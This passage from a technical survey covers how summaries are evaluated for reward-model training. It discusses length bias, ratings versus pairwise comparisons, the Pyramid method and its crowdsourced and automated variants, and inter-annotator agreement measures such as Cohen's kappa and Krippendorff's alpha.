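The reward model had a stronger preference for length than the people it learned from. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers edit summaries to improve them, then measured how often other people and the reward model preferred the edited version. When the edit made the summary longer, people preferred it 88.6 percent of the time and the larger reward model 89.2 percent. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it 76.2 percent of the time and the larger reward model only 66.0 percent.

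Evidence from other tasks on whether people prefer longer responses is mixed. In *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer response in 60.2 percent of comparisons and the model judges chose it in 64.9 percent, though longer responses also differed in content. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found no discernible difference in average length between the responses people preferred and those they rejected.

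### Comparisons or ratings as training data

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) says comparisons are popular because of an assumption that people find them easier than giving absolute scores. Kreutzer and colleagues tested this with university students judging machine translations from German. On a scale where 10 meant very easy, the students' answers averaged 5.7 for comparisons and 4.8 for five-point ratings. Students who made comparisons were also more consistent when they saw the same item again, but the difference was not statistically significant.

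Comparisons can also detect differences that ratings miss. When Wang and colleagues' annotators gave two responses the same helpfulness score, they still consistently preferred one in 45.5 percent of cases.

Researchers can correct ratings, unlike comparisons, for how severely each person scores. In Kreutzer and colleagues' study of translation, students agreed with each other almost equally on ratings and comparisons, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 and 0.24 respectively. Putting each student's ratings on a common scale raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28. Reward models trained on ratings also tracked translation quality better than those trained on comparisons, and ratings of only 800 translations were enough to measurably improve a translation system. But the study was small, and errors in a translated sentence may be easier to score than the choice of what to include in a summary.

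Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgment more directly by collecting both on the same responses. On RewardBench, a reward model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and one trained on comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5. Weighting each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better", raised the comparison model's score to 92.7. Training the ratings model further on the weighted comparisons gave 93.7. The differences are small, but they suggest that ratings and comparisons complement each other and that the strength of a preference is worth using. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also cites evidence that graded comparisons outperform plain choices.

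In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that labels recording only which answer is better can't always identify the best model. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and model 2 gives the better answer to a question about style. One developer cares more about the medical question and another cares more about the style question, but they agree on which answer to each is better, so their labels are identical. Any training method that uses only these labels must pick the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model.

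Win rates may not show how much better one answer is than another, though a defender of Bradley-Terry could argue that they do. Whitfill and Slocum argue that people would almost always reject both a misspelled answer and a dangerous one, so the win rates would be nearly the same. Summaries have the same problem, because people would reject one with a typo about as often as one with an invented fact.

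Their solution is to ask labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected over 25,000 of these judgments, and labelers reported that each took about 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain choice. In a small test where labelers could also say which of two whole models they preferred, training on the payments selected the preferred model 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for training on plain choices. In full training, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often, but the payment method did better on the pairs that labelers considered important and worse on matters of style. The payments were hypothetical, so the amounts may not match what people would really pay.

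Switching between ratings and comparisons can also change which response wins. Bansal and colleagues had people rate responses to instructions on a scale of 1 to 7, and separately had people compare the same responses in pairs. The two methods gave different results for 59 percent of 500 pairs. In 45 percent of all pairs the conflict was mild, with one method producing a tie and the other a winner. In another 14 percent, the methods produced opposite winners, which is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, since a fourth annotator's choice matched the majority of three others only 63 percent of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie.

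The conflict also affected the evaluation of trained models. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 labels to train one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 responses from the same language model, and measured how often the picks beat responses from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparison, random responses won 33.9 percent of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks 39.2 percent, and the comparison-trained model's picks 45.1 percent. When people judged by rating, the ratings-trained model improved on random responses by about 5 points and the comparison-trained model by about 4, so training on comparisons no longer had an advantage.

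## Counting the content units a summary conveys

Ratings and pairwise comparisons both leave the annotator to decide which information matters. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) proposed the Pyramid method, which uses reference summaries to determine this instead. Several people each summarize the same source, and a piece of information is worth more if more of them include it. The annotator then only has to check which of these pieces a new summary conveys.

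### Why one reference is not enough

People disagree about what belongs in a summary, and the same person may choose differently the second time. *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003) describes an early experiment in which six people each selected 20 sentences from ten *Scientific American* articles. On average, all six agreed on only 1.6 of the 20 sentences. People's selections matched their own earlier ones only 55 percent of the time.

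DUC nevertheless scored content against a single reference for several years. A program divided the reference into clause-like pieces, and an assessor estimated how much of each piece the new summary expressed, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 20. The summary's score was the average. Nenkova and Passonneau point out that people who repeated such judgments gave the same answer only 82 percent of the time. In the 2003 results, some human-written summaries scored as low as 0.1 out of 1, while some machine-written ones scored as high as 0.5. A low score could mean a poor summary, or a good one that selected different content from the reference.

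### Building a pyramid

A summary content unit (SCU) is a piece of meaning no longer than a clause. Annotators find SCUs by comparing the reference summaries with one another. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) illustrates this with six references about an industrial espionage case in which an executive named Lopez left General Motors (GM) for Volkswagen (VW).

The annotator first finds sentences with similar meanings in different references. For example, one writer wrote "He left GM for VW in March 1993", another mentioned VW's hiring of Lopez, and a third referred to his "recruitment", leaving readers to infer from context that VW recruited him. The annotator marks the relevant words in each reference and labels their shared meaning "Lopez left GM for VW". All six references express this meaning, so the summary content unit (SCU) has a weight of 6.

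Three of the six also give the date, which becomes a separate SCU, "Lopez changes employers in March 1993", with a weight of 3. Other details in the same sentences, such as the colleagues who moved with him, go into other SCUs. The annotator divides information that appears in only one reference into clauses, and each clause becomes an SCU with a weight of 1.

SCUs with the same weight form a tier. Usually, few SCUs appear in every reference summary and many appear in only one, so the tiers form a pyramid when stacked with the heaviest on top. In Nenkova and Passonneau's study of 100-word summaries, four references produced about 34 to 40 SCUs, and ten produced about 60.

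### Turning units into a score

To score a new summary, an annotator marks which SCUs it expresses, in whatever words, and adds up their weights. If D(i) is the number of the summary's units in tier i of a pyramid with n tiers, the total weight is

D = 1 × D(1) + 2 × D(2) + … + n × D(n)

A raw total would favor long summaries, so the method divides it by the highest total that a summary of a given size could reach. Suppose four references produced a pyramid with 2, 3, 5 and 10 units in tiers 4, 3, 2 and 1. A new summary has six units, one of which is not in the pyramid.

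| Tier | Units in the pyramid | Units in the summary | Weight earned | Best possible with six units | Best possible with eight units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not in the pyramid | – | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Total | 20 | 6 | 13 | 19 | 23 |

The original pyramid score compares a summary with the best possible summary containing the same number of content units. An ideal six-unit summary would use both units from tier 4, all three from tier 3 and any one from tier 2, for a total of 19.

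original score = 13 / 19 = 0.68

Tier 2 has five units, so five different summaries would be equally good. The method thus allows for good writers who choose different content.

The modified score compares the summary with an ideal summary that has as many content units as the average reference. If the references average eight content units, the best possible total is 23.

modified score = 13 / 23 = 0.57

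The two scores can differ a lot for short summaries. A summary that conveys a single fact from tier 4 gets an original score of 4/4, or 1, because no other single fact could score higher. Its modified score is 4/23, or 0.17, because it omits almost everything else. The modified score also takes less work to compute, since annotators don't have to count units that are not in the pyramid.

### How many references a pyramid needs

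A pyramid built from too few references has the same problem as a single reference. Nenkova and Passonneau studied this with three DUC 2003 topics. Each topic already had four human summaries, and students with strong verbal skills wrote six more for each, so the researchers could score any summary against pyramids built from one to nine of the others.

One summary's score ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8 depending on which single reference it was scored against. A summary about a crisis at Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against a pyramid built from three references but only 0.52 against one built from nine. The summary included three quarters of the facts that all three references shared, but it left out the airline's failed negotiations with Cathay Pacific and the president's role in ending a strike, which became important once more writers had contributed references. A pyramid score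 comes with a list of what the summary is missing, unlike a rating or a preference.

The researchers then compared pairs of summaries, counting score differences smaller than 0.06 as ties and taking the nine-reference pyramid's results as correct. Pyramids built from one reference gave the wrong result for 35 percent of comparisons, compared with 14 percent for four references and 10 percent for five. With four or more references, a clearly better summary never scored clearly lower than a worse one. The researchers concluded that four or five references were enough for these topics. However, the smaller pyramids shared some references with the nine-reference pyramid, so their results would have converged somewhat anyway.

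Teufel and van Halteren, who had analyzed summaries in a similar way, concluded that 20 to 30 references were necessary. Nenkova and colleagues attribute this higher number to a stricter test, which required the ranking to stay almost the same even when scores were very close. In their example, six systems score from 0.69 down to 0.64 with one set of references and from 0.64 up to 0.69 with another. The ranking is completely reversed, although the systems differ by at most 0.05 with either set. Four or five references are therefore enough to detect large differences in content, but may not be enough to rank nearly equal systems.

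### Whether different annotators reach the same score

Building a pyramid takes judgment, because the annotator decides where one unit ends and another begins. Nenkova and Passonneau each built one independently from the same four summaries about Philippine Airlines, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81. The four summaries' scores changed by at most 0.08 depending on whose pyramid they used. They had invented the method, though, so other annotators might agree less.

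In the harder test of DUC 2005, a team at Columbia University built pyramids for 20 topics, and 26 participants and volunteers matched summaries to them without training and under time pressure. For each of six topics, two people independently matched all 27 summaries. Their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.49 to 0.68, but the correlations between their modified scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, since two annotators can mark different units and still arrive at similar totals.

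Changing the annotator changed a summary's modified score by 0.056 on average. Nenkova and colleagues consider this good because it is below 0.06, their threshold for a meaningful difference. But the margin is small, so for many individual summaries the choice of annotator probably affected the score as much as a small difference in quality would. The largest changes were on a topic where one annotator was short of time and had skipped a consistency check.

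Passonneau, Nenkova and colleagues report in *Applying the Pyramid Method in DUC 2005* that the best systems scored about half as well as people, and that few of the differences between systems were statistically significant. The pyramids also ranked the systems much as simpler methods did. Two NIST assessors had rated how well each summary answered the topic's question, and their ratings correlated at 0.83 with each other across the 25 automatic systems. The modified pyramid score correlated at 0.81 with one assessor's ratings and 0.90 with the other's. It also correlated at 0.90 with ROUGE's score for two-word sequences.

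If the goal is to rank systems, a pyramid may therefore add little to a few minutes of computation, but it is more useful for judging individual summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau ranked human-written summaries of the same articles by the single words each shared with the references. The correlation between this ranking and the nine-reference pyramid's was never above 0.35, however many references they used.

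### Pyramids by crowdworkers

Pyramids are slow to build, and annotators have to learn detailed guidelines, so only a few DUC and TAC evaluations used them. Gillick and Liu had suggested that crowdworkers might do better with pyramids than with ratings. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (Shapira, Gabay and colleagues, 2019) introduced LitePyramids, a version designed for crowdworkers.

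Two crowdworkers read each reference and each copied out eight short statements, editing them so that they made sense on their own. The researchers removed overlong statements and duplicates from the same reference, which left about 51 statements per topic from four references, and drew 32 of these at random. Five other crowdworkers then judged whether each statement could be inferred from a system's summary. The researchers excluded workers who often disagreed with the rest and took the majority judgment for each statement. A summary's score is the percentage of the 32 statements that it conveys.

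Nobody merges statements from different references or assigns weights, which would be difficult for crowdworkers. Instead, the random draw roughly weights each fact by the number of writers who included it. If four writers included a fact, up to four versions of it are among the 51 statements. When all four are there, an average of 2.5 are among the 32 drawn, compared with 0.6 for a fact that only one writer included. The chance of missing the fact is under 2 percent if it has four versions and 37 percent if it has one. A summary still loses credit if the draw omits important information that the summary contains, and Shapira and colleagues found topics where this seemed to have happened.

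They tested the method by comparing its scores with those from the experts' full pyramids. On DUC 2006, the systems' LitePyramids scores correlated with the experts' at 0.74, compared with 0.60 for ratings by NIST's assessors. On ten topics from DUC 2005, both correlations were 0.81. The comparison somewhat favors LitePyramids, because LitePyramids and the full pyramids both measure content from the same references, while the assessors rated how well a summary answered a question.

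Evidence from repeating the evaluation doesn't have this problem. When the researchers had crowdworkers match the statements again for eight systems, the scores changed by an average of 10 percent. In Gillick and Liu's similar test with crowdworkers' ratings, the change was 24 percent.

Collecting statements cost $4.80 per topic, and matching them cost $5.40 for each system's summary. At those prices, evaluating eight systems on 44 topics would cost about $2,100, compared with the $55 Gillick and Liu paid for ratings. Using three crowdworkers per statement instead of five would save money, but it lowered the correlation with the experts by about 0.08 on DUC 2006 and 0.06 on DUC 2005.

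### Smaller units and single references

Many newer collections have only one reference summary per article, so every unit has the same weight. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, adapted the method to such collections by dividing references into atomic content units (ACUs), facts so small that dividing them further wouldn't make an annotator's decision clearer. They wrote the units themselves, following guidelines. For each sentence, they wrote one unit for the main statement and one for each additional fact, repeating only as much of the main statement as the fact needed to make sense. Each reference took two to five minutes, and the whole project took about 150 hours.

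Crowdworkers then checked which units appeared in each system's summary. They had to pass a test, have at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 98 percent approval rate, and live in the United States or the United Kingdom. Liu and colleagues set the pay to average $12 an hour. For most of the data, three workers judged each summary. Their judgments had an alpha of 0.75, compared with an average of 0.49 for the crowdworkers' ratings in SummEval.

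The basic score is the fraction of a reference's units that the summary conveys. Nothing in it discourages length, and a system could get full marks by copying out the entire article. DUC had avoided this with a word limit. Liu and colleagues instead multiply the score by a penalty if the summary is longer than the reference:

penalty = e^((1 − L) / α)

Here L is the summary's length divided by the reference's, and α, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's α, controls how severe the penalty is. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, α is set to 2, so a summary 40 percent longer than its reference keeps e^−0.2, or 82 percent, of its score.

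The penalty can change a ranking considerably. Of the 12 systems Liu and colleagues tested on these articles, GSum wrote the longest summaries and came second on the basic score but fourth after the penalty. GLOBAL wrote the shortest and rose from last to fifth. Liu and colleagues chose α so that scores would no longer correlate with length, which assumes that a longer summary shouldn't score higher for conveying more. They recommend treating length as a separate quality, since readers differ in how much detail they want. They also compared the ACU scores with three kinds of rating, which produced very different rankings.

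A summary still gets either full credit for an ACU or none. Suppose a reference says that a British firm developed a malaria vaccine, and a summary says that the vaccine took 30 years to develop. The summary gets no credit for the part of the fact it conveys. *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the reference into questions and answers. A program finds each verb, and a crowdworker writes questions about it, such as what was developed and who developed it. The summary in the example gets credit for answering the first question but not the second.

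Basing the units on verbs is meant to leave less to the writer's discretion. Two other crowdworkers checked each question and answer, and they agreed with each other 90.7 percent of the time. References averaged 17 question-and-answer pairs, compared with 11 ACUs. For 21 percent of the verbs, a summary conveyed only some of the pairs, so larger units would have missed partly correct information. Three crowdworkers judged whether each pair was present, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.74.

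Unlike ROUGE, QAPyramid gives credit for paraphrases. GPT-4 scored 0.13 on ROUGE's measure of two-word sequences, while BRIO, a system trained on the same kind of references, scored 0.24. Their QAPyramid scores were almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.56.

### Automating the two steps

Researchers can reuse a set of content units for every new system, but someone has to match the units to each new summary. Automating the matching therefore saves more work in the long run than automating the writing of the units.

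Attempts to automate the pyramid method began soon after it appeared. *Automation of Summary Evaluation by the Pyramid Method* (2005) describes experiments that grouped phrases by the words they shared. In 2018, Gao, Warner and Passonneau's *PyrEval* automated both steps by representing phrases as lists of numbers and grouping those with similar meanings. On 20 student summaries, its scores correlated with manual pyramid scores at 0.89. On the DUC and TAC news topics, the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.55, depending on the year, and for some topics it was slightly negative. The program handled compound nouns and sentences containing "and" poorly.

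Zhang and Bansal (2021), in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, kept the human-written units but used an entailment model, a language model that estimates how likely one text is to imply another, to match them to summaries. In a fully automatic version, a second program extracted the units by finding who did what to whom in each sentence. This extraction worked poorly on complicated sentences, so they trained another program to predict which sentences those would be and used human-written units for them. Using human-written units for half the sentences instead of all of them lowered the correlation with manual scores for individual TAC summaries by only 0.01.

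Large language models then made it easier to write the units automatically. Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, had GPT-4 divide references into units and compared these units with human-written ones and with whole sentences. They used the same entailment model to match all three. The table gives the correlation of each type's scores with manual pyramid scores for individual summaries.

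| Units | XSum | CNN and Daily Mail | TAC 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Whole sentences | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

Human-written units had the largest advantage on XSum, whose references are very short. A short reference has few sentences to match, so dividing them makes more difference. On TAC 2009, where each topic had four long references, whole sentences did slightly better than GPT-4's units. The choice of unit hardly mattered for ranking systems, since all three kinds had correlations of at least 0.92. The entailment model was trained on human-written units, which may have given them a small advantage. Still, when Nawrath and colleagues inspected the units, they found GPT-4's about as good as the human-written ones, so units that look equally good to a reader can differ in how well they work for scoring.

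Language models can also do the matching. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's judgments of whether a question-and-answer pair was present scored 85 out of 100 for agreement with the crowdworkers' majority. When people wrote the pairs and GPT-4o matched them, the ranking of ten systems was almost the same as with human matching, with a Kendall correlation (a measure of how similarly two methods order items) of 0.96. When a program also wrote the pairs, the correlation fell to 0.73. The correlations for individual summaries were lower, at 0.63 and 0.55 respectively, so automation evidently worked better for comparing systems than for judging a particular summary.

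*SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) uses no human references. Nine language models summarize the same article, another model extracts the units, and a program groups units that mean the same thing. Each unit's value is the size of its group, so a fact that five models mention is worth about 5. A summary's score is the total value of its units divided by the square root of its length. The researchers used these scores to rank summaries, then trained a smaller model to prefer the higher-ranked ones.

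On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the smaller model trained this way had a single-word ROUGE score of 44.8, compared with 43.8 for one trained on the same summaries without any ranking. It did worse on BLEURT, another automatic score, with 51.7 against 53.3. The calculation resembles a pyramid, but the weights measure what language models tend to include. If the models tend to mention the same trivial detail or make the same mistake, summaries that contain it will rank higher.

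### How objective the score is

Annotators can agree more easily when matching one small fact at a time than when judging a whole summary, but people still have to decide what counts as one fact. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible, and how the content is divided affects the score. In the worked example above, if another annotator had split the tier-4 unit that the summary conveyed into two, the summary would have seven units with a total weight of 17, and the best possible total would be 23. The original score would rise from 0.68 to 0.74, although the summary and the references hadn't changed.

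The units also overlap. A summary cannot convey that Lopez changed employers in March 1993 without conveying that he changed employers, so a summary that omits the move also loses credit for the date. Nenkova and Passonneau recognized that treating related units as independent was a simplification. In *QAPyramid*, the same information can earn credit more than once if it is attached to several verbs.

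Dividing the same references into different units can change how summaries score. Zhang and colleagues compared their scores with ACU scores for five systems' summaries of the same 50 articles. For both methods, people matched the units to the summaries, with an alpha of about 0.75. The two methods ranked the systems similarly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.80, but the correlation for individual summaries was only 0.44. High agreement among annotators shows that they apply one set of units consistently, but another set might still favor a different summary.

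The method also has the reference writers, rather than the annotators, decide what is important. With a single reference, that decision rests with one writer. Nenkova and colleagues assume that the writers are equally capable, but the writers' choices also depend on what they think the summary is for. If four news editors summarized the Eastfield story, most of them would probably include the closure, the cracks and the cost of repairs. Four members of a local history society might give more space to the pool's opening in 1974 and the children who learned to swim there. Each group would produce a valid pyramid, and a summary that scored well against one could score badly against the other.

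The summary in broken English ("Council pool close vote Tuesday") would score high on the editors' pyramid because it conveys all the main facts. Pyramid scores ignore grammar and sentence order. Nenkova and colleagues intended the scores to be used alongside a separate evaluation of the writing, as they were at DUC 2005.

Pyramid scores are also a poor check on accuracy. If a summary gets a fact in the pyramid wrong, it earns no credit for it. If it adds a false claim about something else, the original score counts that claim as a unit with no weight, just as it would a true but unimportant detail. Adding either one to the six-unit summary above would raise the best possible total to 21 and lower the score from 0.68 to 0.62. The modified score would stay at 0.57, because it doesn't count units outside the pyramid. And if a reference contains an error, an accurate summary loses credit for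 leaving it out.

To check accuracy, annotators do the opposite, dividing the new summary into units and looking for each one in the source. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their question-and-answer pairs could also be used this way.

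## Measuring how far annotators agree

Crowdworkers who matched content units to summaries had an alpha of about 0.75, while those who rated coherence for Steen and Markert had only 0.22. Yet the system averages from those coherence ratings were very steady. The same judgments can score high on one measure of agreement and low on another because each measure estimates something different.

| Measure | What it estimates |
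|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | how often two annotators give the same label |
| Cohen's kappa | how far two particular annotators agree beyond what their own labeling habits would produce by chance |
| Fleiss's kappa | the same for any pair from a group, using the group's overall labeling habits |
| Krippendorff's alpha | how close the scores for one summary are, compared with scores picked from the whole set |
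| Correlation between group averages | whether two groups' average scores rise and fall together |

### Correcting for chance

Percentage agreement is easy to understand but depends partly on luck. Two people choosing at random between two labels agree half the time, and with three labels they agree a third of the time. Luck plays a larger part when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two annotators each call 90 of 100 summaries good:

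| | B says good | B says bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says good | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| A says bad | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose two annotators each label 90 of 100 summaries "good", and they agree on 82 of the 100. We would expect the same agreement if each had picked 90 at random without reading anything. Both would say "good" for 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, and both would say "bad" for 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, for a total of 82 percent.

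Cohen's kappa subtracts this expected agreement, Ae, from the observed agreement, Ao, and divides by the most that the annotators could have gained over chance:

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Here κ = (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. If the annotators had agreed on six of the ten bad summaries instead of one, they would have agreed on 92 summaries overall, and kappa would be 0.10/0.18, or 0.56.

Some researchers consider it a paradox that annotators can agree on 82 percent of items and still have a kappa of 0. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, defend the result. When nearly all the summaries are good, an annotator who labels every one good without reading it will usually be right, so the test is whether annotators agree on the rare bad ones.

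Fleiss's kappa uses the same formula for any number of annotators. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who agree, averaged over the summaries. If two of three annotators call a summary good, one of the three possible pairs agrees. Fleiss calculates chance agreement by pooling everyone's labels and adding up the squares of each label's share, whereas Cohen uses each annotator's own shares.

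The choice between Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa matters if one annotator is more lenient. Suppose A calls 90 percent of summaries good, B calls 50 percent good, and they agree on 60 percent. Chance agreement is 0.50 by Cohen's method, which uses each annotator's own rates, and 0.58 by Fleiss's, which pools them. Kappa is therefore 0.20 by Cohen's method and 0.05 by Fleiss's. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when researchers want to know whether other annotators would produce similar labels, and note that the two methods usually give similar results.

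### Agreement on numbered scales

Both kappas treat a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Do / De

For interval scores, where each step on the scale counts as equal, Do is the average squared difference between two annotators' scores for the same summary. De is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole set. Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree, and 0 if two scores for the same summary differ as much, on average, as two scores picked at random.

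Suppose two annotators score four summaries of mixed quality, and then four good ones:

| | Mixed summaries | Good summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of scores | 1 and 2; 3 and 3; 4 and 5; 5 and 5 | 4 and 5; 5 and 5; 5 and 4; 4 and 4 |
| Do | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| De | 4.57 | 0.57 |
| Alpha | 0.89 | 0.13 |

The annotators' scores are equally close in both sets, but alpha falls from 0.89 to 0.13 because quality varies so little in the second set.

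Alpha also allows for missing scores, which is useful when each crowdworker judges only a few items, but its value depends on how researchers define the distance between scores. In Krippendorff's example of four people judging 12 items, alpha is 0.74 if researchers treat the scores as unordered labels, 0.82 if they treat them as ranks and 0.85 if they treat them as equally spaced.

Researchers have not settled on what counts as a good value. Many computational linguists consider 0.8 good and anything from 0.67 to 0.8 enough for tentative conclusions, but under a medical convention, values above 0.6 are "substantial". *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) surveyed 135 papers in which people evaluated computer-generated text and found that only 24 reported how far the annotators agreed. The average alpha in the papers that used it was 0.62, which is substantial under the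 medical convention but below the 0.67 that many computational linguists require for even tentative conclusions.

### When correlation is enough

Suppose a severe annotator gives three summaries 1, 2 and 3, and a generous one gives the same summaries 3, 4 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha is 0, but the correlation is 1 because both annotators put the summaries in the same order with the same gaps. Amidei and colleagues therefore recommend reporting correlation alongside agreement. They also quote Krippendorff's objection that correlation measures only whether one person's scores predict another's, not whether the scores are equal. That difference matters most when the design is unbalanced, because an annotator's severity can then affect the results.

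Correlations between groups' average scores can also be high when individuals disagree, if the groups are large enough. Iskender and colleagues repeatedly split 24 crowdworkers' ratings of each summary into two groups of 12. For overall quality, the mean correlation between the two groups' average scores was 0.87. When they compared random groups of three with three workers from an earlier experiment, the correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.75 across the qualities rated. They recommend about ten crowdworkers per summary.

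### Why careful annotators disagree

When two summaries are almost equally good, small differences in attention can decide which one an annotator chooses. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other less often when one of their later models had written both summaries. Agreement on ratings also falls when summaries vary little in quality, as in the example above.

The criterion may also be vague. Dai and colleagues point out that SummEval's definition of consistency covers both whether the facts in a summary match the article and whether the summary reproduces all the facts accurately. One annotator might therefore lower the score for an omission, while another looks only for false statements.

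Clearer instructions can remove some disagreement between annotators, but not disagreement that comes from differences in taste. Amidei and colleagues repeatedly revised their guidelines for judging computer-generated questions and still couldn't eliminate disagreement. They attribute it to differences in background knowledge, education and ideas about language. In an earlier paper, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018) warned that pushing annotators toward agreement could reward text that is less like natural human language.

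### Why agreement doesn't prove accuracy

Annotators can also agree because they make the same mistake. If they all judge thoroughness by length and never open the source, they will consistently choose the longer summary. Agreement shows that they apply the same standard, but not that the standard measures what the researchers intended.

Discussion can raise agreement without making new judgments more reliable. Iskender and colleagues had two linguistics students separately rate 50 summaries that crowdworkers had made by copying sentences from forum posts, then meet to discuss their differences. Their kappa for overall quality rose from 0.23 to 0.64. The same students later rated 27 summaries that a program had made in the same way, and their kappa was −0.04 when they rated separately and 0.72 after discussion. The test was imperfect because the program's summaries could be unnatural and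 hard to judge, but the students evidently didn't carry over the shared standard from their first discussions.

Iskender and colleagues consider such meetings necessary for reliable expert ratings, but acknowledge that the discussion naturally makes ratings converge. It may correct oversights, but agreement afterward doesn't show that a third expert would reach the same decision. The same problem arises when annotators see each other's scores. If one copies the other, kappa is 1 even though only one of them made a judgment. Artstein and Poesio stress that annotators must work independently and follow written instructions for their agreement to show that others could reproduce the results. They add that long-term collaborators may agree because they know the purpose of the research, not because the instructions are clear.

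### Steady rankings from unsteady scores

Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation*, used repeated summaries to check whether NIST's assessors agreed with themselves. Research groups at TAC could submit two versions of a system, which sometimes produced identical summaries. The same assessor judged both copies, usually with many other summaries in between. Each yearly evaluation from 2008 to 2011 contained between 230 and 430 such pairs.

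In 2011, the assessors' alphas for scoring identical summaries ranged from 0.49 to 0.93 for overall responsiveness and from 0.52 to 0.87 for readability. Pyramid scores were more consistent, at 0.87 to 0.98.

These inconsistencies hardly affected the ranking of systems. When Owczarzak and colleagues removed all the topics judged by the two least consistent assessors, the new rankings correlated with the originals at about 0.95 or higher for all three kinds of score. The two rankings shared most of their topics, so a high correlation was likely anyway. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), which reports an evaluation of search engines, provides a stricter test because second assessors relabeled the same 28 sets of results. They sometimes disagreed with the first assessors about individual documents, but the two rankings of systems correlated at 0.83 or higher on the main measures.

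Averaging scores over many articles shows more reliably which system is better. Suppose system A's summary of every article is truly 0.3 points better than system B's, and each score has an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. A will score higher than B on a single article 58 percent of the time, and its average over 100 articles will be higher 98 percent of the time.

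Rankings are less trustworthy when systems are very close or annotators share a bias. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that human rankings in newer collections, including SummEval, still varied considerably. Collecting more judgments had diminishing returns, so the paper recommends better training or protocols.

### What a reward model learns from inconsistent labels

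A reward model learns from individual judgments, often with only one label per pair, and must then score individual summaries, without the averaging that makes a system ranking more stable. Owczarzak and colleagues tested a similar case with CLASSY, an automatic score fitted to earlier human ratings. Removing the topics judged by the least consistent assessors from its training data improved its correlation with new human scores in 12 of 20 comparisons. The largest gain was from 0.83 to 0.89, but none of the gains was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that more consistent labels help.

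A model can learn from labels that contain random mistakes if it has enough data. Suppose careful labelers would prefer summary A to summary B 90 percent of the time, but a random 20 percent of labels get reversed. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the summaries' scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0, but A still scores higher.

*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) showed by simulation that mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. Reidsma and Carletta created artificial items with known correct labels, introduced errors into the labels, and trained a neural network on them. When the errors were random, the network was more accurate than the faulty test labels suggested. But if the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and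 test labels with the same fault could make it look more accurate than it was. This could happen even with a kappa above 0.8 if the real relationship in the data was weak. Similarly, if labelers favor long summaries, testing a reward model on more of their labels won't reveal the problem.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether one annotator's labels predict another's on only the items where the two disagree. A relationship would reveal a pattern in their disagreements, although finding none wouldn't rule one out. Artstein and Poesio agree that kappa is a poor guide to whether a model can learn from labels, but they argue that researchers still need reasonable agreement as evidence that what the model learns is meaningful.

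### Disagreement as information

Some researchers think disagreement is worth keeping. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) presents CrowdTruth, a method that treats disagreement as a possible sign of an unclear item, an ambiguous set of labels or a poor worker. In the paper's example, ten people describe a sound. Five write "animal", three "dog barking" and two "walking". A majority vote keeps only "animal", but CrowdTruth keeps all three descriptions, with scores of 0.79, 0.47 and 0.31.

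They compared this approach with majority voting on four tasks, such as identifying medical relations in sentences, and reported that it produced better labels. None of the tasks involved summaries, and the reference answers came partly from the crowd. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to record that four of seven labelers chose one summary of the wedding-dress post, rather than only that it won.

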